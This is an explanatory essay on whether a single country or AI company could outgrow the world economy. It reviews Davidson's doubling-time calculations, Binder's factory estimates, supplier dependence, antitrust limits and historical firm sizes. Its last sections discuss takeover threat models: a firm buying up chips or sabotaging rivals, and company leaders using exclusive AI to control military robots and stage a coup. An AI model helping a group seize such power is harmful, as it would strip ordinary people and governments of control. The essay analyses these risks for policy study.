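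A note to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expresses an economic lead in years. At 3 percent growth, an economy 50 percent larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead. But once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large. Kokotajlo illustrates the same point with two cars on a motorway.

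Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines gradually take over the production of both goods and ideas, but growth accelerates very slowly because the tasks that people still do hold back everything else. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) replies that displaced workers could move to those tasks, so production could grow twentyfold even if people still had to do one task in 20.

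### Trade and copying

Countries that trade with each other grow together. If the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output, stopped trading, the countries that produce the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the others without trading with them.

Davidson thinks the leader in AI might come to produce more than the rest of the world combined. He says Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73 percent of world output. But by the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, Britain's share only tripled between 1700 and 1870, from about 3 to 9 percent, and one has to start in 1500 to find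 an eightfold rise. If American output tripled relative to the rest, the United States would have exactly half. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so a bloc would not need any such rise.

No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to work out how to build the chip-printing machines that the Dutch company ASML makes. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that began with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and at very high growth rates it would soon recover the lost output. It could also reduce its trade gradually.

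He finds the spread of technology a more convincing objection, since copying helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for decades. To prevent copying, a government would have to stop its own companies from selling abroad, which would cost them a great deal of money. Their AI would be most useful when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. For example, American AI might show German workers how to make advanced robots, which would then be in Germany.

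Davidson therefore expects a lot of copying unless a government makes a large, coordinated effort to stop it. He thinks the most likely such effort is the United States and its allies extending their limits on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. Members of that bloc might hesitate, because they could later be left behind in the same way. If 51 people out of a hundred can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can then do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology might hold the bloc together, and a single country's government can stop part of the country from breaking away.

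### One firm and nine months

A firm is easier to coordinate than a country, so it could more easily refuse sales that would help others catch up. But it starts with far less. Davidson's route for a firm has three steps:

1. It automates AI research before anyone else and gains a temporary lead.
2. It turns the lead into a monopoly on the best AI, for example by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. Since AI would by then do far more thinking than people, the firm would control nearly all of the world's mental work.
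3. It uses this AI to build robots and factories that make more robots and factories, until it owns over half of the world's physical capital.

The firm has to finish before somebody else automates AI research and obtains a similar number of chips. Davidson puts the rest of the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, which is four times a yearly world output of about $100 trillion. No firm could buy that much. Suppose instead that it acquires $1 trillion of capital, has nine months left, and can make its capital double every month:

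$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

The firm needs 8.6 doublings to reach $400 trillion, at which point it would own more than everyone else combined. How soon it gets there depends almost entirely on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Firm's capital after nine months | Share of the world's capital | Time to reach $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 56% | 8.6 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 2% | 2.2 years |
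| 6 months | $2.8 trillion | 0.7% | 4.3 years |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 0.4% | 8.6 years |

*The industrial explosion*, which Davidson wrote with Rose Hadshar, estimates that capital would double about once a year after AI reached human level, assuming current physical technology. At that rate, the firm would not come close to being larger than the rest of the economy. Its rivals would have equally good AI while the firm still owned less than half a percent of the world's capital, and from then on their capital would grow as fast as the firm's.

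The table is too pessimistic about the firm in one respect. Much of the world's capital consists of houses, shops and offices, which are of little use for making robots. If only a tenth of the $400 trillion matters, the firm needs 5.3 doublings, which would take 16 months at three months each. That is still much longer than the four to nine months by which leading AI models have recently been ahead. In another respect the calculation is too optimistic, because it values the last robot at the price of the first. As in Nordhaus's example of the alchemist, making $512 trillion worth of machines at today's prices would make them much cheaper.

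### Davidson's revision

Davidson later decided that he had started measuring the firm's lead too early. He had originally argued that the rest of the world, once it had human-level AI and more capital than the firm, would build more in its next doubling than the firm had ever built, learn more from doing so, and soon have better technology too. A reader asked why the calculation used the growth rate just after AI reached human level, since AI would keep improving. In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson agreed that the lead should be measured only from when the leader's software explosion ends. It then lasts until rivals have AI that is about as good.

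The change helps the firm, which would have much more capable AI than he had assumed and more time to experiment with robots. It could also improve its designs with each doubling of its capital, while the rest of the world might build just as many machines in a single generation and learn less from them. The same reader pointed out that the capital need not double every month from the start. If its growth rate doubles with every three doublings, the first doubling can take 2.4 months.

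Davidson then thought the most plausible version was perhaps one in which the firm has a six-month lead and $250 billion of capital, which doubles about every month at first and then faster. To overtake $400 trillion, its capital would have to double 10.6 times in six months, or once every 17 days on average. Davidson would still bet against the firm managing this.

### How fast can factories copy themselves?

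Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has made the most detailed estimates of the doubling time. He used the American government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and assumed that robots and computers replaced all workers. A robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour does about $260,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Growth is therefore limited by how fast steelworks, power stations and machine shops can produce more of themselves, rather than by robots.

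In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that a fully automated economy using today's production methods could double in about a year if it reinvested all its output, though consumption might raise that to around two years. In the third part, he lets production methods change to suit cheap labour. He removes offices and driver's cabs, uses cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and brings back some methods from as early as 1947 that needed more workers but less equipment. The doubling time then falls to between four and eight months, and he doubts that existing methods could do much better. Even a three-month doubling time would therefore require new technology.

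Building time is a further obstacle to doubling every month. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which is about the best that anyone now achieves for a large plant. Because builders add materials gradually, the average delay between spending a dollar and producing anything with it is about half that time, or nearly three months. With a three-month delay, only an eighth of the capital the firm has paid for is working, because the total has doubled three times since the firm paid for that part. To keep the firm doubling every month, that eighth would have to produce its own value in new capital every five or six days.

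Binder assumes no new inventions, but Davidson's firm would have superhuman AI to make them. Smaller factories might copy themselves faster, because many industrial processes run faster when the equipment is smaller. A reader of Binder's series calculated that a machine shop at one-fifth of normal size could copy itself in about five weeks. Kokotajlo thinks the chance is between 5 and 50 percent that superintelligent AI could design and build something like self-copying microscopic machines in under three months. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5 percent. Nobody has built any such system, so these are judgements about what very capable AI might invent.

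The firm would also start in an economy that makes too little machinery for rapid growth. Machinery is about 1 percent of American output, but it would be 17 percent of the output of an economy growing as fast as possible. Binder calculates in the second part that after full automation, the whole economy's energy output would take about four years to double, and about two years to double again. A small automated sector could grow faster than that by buying machines from everyone else, but other investors would want the same machines, and prices would rise.

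### Suppliers, investors and customers

Anthropic's stock market filing illustrates how far a leading AI company is from self-sufficiency. Sales of Claude models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026). All three companies also compete with Anthropic, invest in it and rent it computers. Anthropic has committed to pay them almost $270 billion for computing, whether or not it uses the capacity. The chipmaker TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) quotes the filing's warning that these relationships could "adversely affect our access to compute".

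A supplier with no competitor could also demand a large share of the gains. If the leading firm needed ASML's machines and knowledge, ASML could charge a very high price, or wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo replies that the firm could buy ASML, hire its staff, steal its data or pay its suppliers to work for the firm instead. Davidson doubts that theft would work, since such companies already guard against it, and he thinks going around ASML would take many months, which could be enough to lose a race of six or nine months.

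Some people conclude from this kind of dependence that advanced AI will come from many interdependent firms. A model developer needs investors, chipmakers and data centre owners, all of whom can bargain with it. It also needs other companies to adapt its models for hospitals, banks and factories, and those companies keep part of the value. Serving customers leaves it with fewer chips for its own research. On this view, even a sudden jump in AI's abilities would leave many firms with a share of the money and some say in what happens.

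The ecosystem view describes the AI industry of 2026 well, but it is more convincing about money than about control. According to thezvi, Anthropic's founders will largely keep control of the company through a special class of share, so its investors may have little power to restrain it. The company also had $131 billion on hand, about an eighth of the trillion dollars in Davidson's sum, but a firm valued at $2 trillion could raise the whole trillion by selling new shares that made up a third of the company. The ecosystem view also gets weaker as AI improves, because a firm whose AI could design chips, run factories and sell its own products would need fewer partners.

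Pressure to sell its AI would not necessarily stop the firm either. Kokotajlo suggests it could keep its best AI for itself, sell the second-best, and spend the income on materials and factories. This works only while the second-best AI is better than anything its rivals offer.

### Antitrust law and government orders

American antitrust law restricts mergers and the abuse of a monopoly but allows a company to become large by making better products, so it bears mainly on Davidson's second step. In August 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called competition among developers of language models "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He was more worried that a company might use or acquire a monopoly in chips, energy or construction, the things Davidson's firm would need to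 buy up.

Enforcers also have reasons to hold back. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of antitrust at the Justice Department, wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space globally", though without unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Some interventions could have mixed effects. Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, argues that the authorities should undo the stakes that cloud companies hold in AI developers. That might increase competition, but it would also reduce developers' dependence on other companies.

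The slowness of antitrust suits is a bigger problem. The government sued Standard Oil in 1906 and the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911. The suit that opened Bell's patents took seven years. Authorities can review a large merger before it happens, but a lawsuit against a monopoly would probably outlast a nine-month race.

Governments can act much faster on grounds of national security. In 2026 the United States temporarily put export controls on Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, according to Binder. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) quotes an executive who recalls that Anthropic had to block foreign nationals from its top models, and that the only way to comply in time was to switch them off for everyone. A firm visibly turning a trillion dollars of factories into hundreds of trillions would alarm any government,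 especially because those factories could make weapons. Davidson's firm succeeds only if it can persuade the authorities to leave it alone, or make them too dependent on its services to intervene.

### How large have firms been?

Past firms have dominated important technologies without becoming a large part of the economy. The US Commissioner of Corporations reported in 1907 that Standard Oil and its affiliates had refined about 84 percent of the country's crude oil in 1904. General Motors made about half of America's cars in 1955, when its sales, listed by Fortune as $12.4 billion, equaled about 3 percent of American output. Walmart's annual report shows sales of $681 billion in the year to January 2025, the most of any company at the time. Those sales equaled well under 1 percent of world output, and about three-quarters of the revenue paid for the goods Walmart resold.

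ASML is an even clearer case. It is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but according to its annual report, its 2024 sales were about €28 billion, roughly 0.03 percent of world output. Its customers and their customers receive most of the value its machines make possible. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, sustained for a full year, would be about 0.07 percent of world output.

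To produce more than everyone else combined, a firm would need a share of world output hundreds of times Walmart's. The record is strong evidence that a monopoly on one technology does not normally make a firm anywhere near that large. It is weaker evidence about a firm that can manufacture its own workers, because every firm in the comparison had to hire and pay people.

### Power without outgrowing anyone

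The English East India Company became a government, which gave it far more power than its sales would suggest. The historian William Dalrymple writes in *The Anarchy* (2019) that by 1803 the Company had an army of nearly 200,000 men, about twice the size of Britain's. It taxed much of India, which by Maddison's estimates produced about 16 percent of the world's output in 1820. The Company did not have to outproduce India to rule it. But it depended on the British state, which supervised it more and more closely and took over its territories in 1858.

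An AI company might also gain power through a state. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how company leaders or officials could obtain exclusive access to the most capable AI, use it to develop autonomous weapons or take control of military robots, and seize power with only part of a country's forces, as past coups have done with a few battalions. Kokotajlo suggests a less violent possibility, in which the leading company persuades the government to combine every American company's chips in one national project to beat China. If the leading company's managers and models ran the project, the company would gain its rivals' computing power without buying it.

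These routes require much less growth than Davidson's calculation, so his result offers little reassurance about them. They depend instead on whether officials, soldiers and courts would cooperate, and on whether the government kept control of the project.

Economic size also doesn't guarantee a decisive strategic advantage. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson accepted that he should have addressed this, but replied that a country so far ahead would probably find a way to disable its rivals' weapons eventually. A firm would have to do the same while its own government, which may also have nuclear weapons, was watching.
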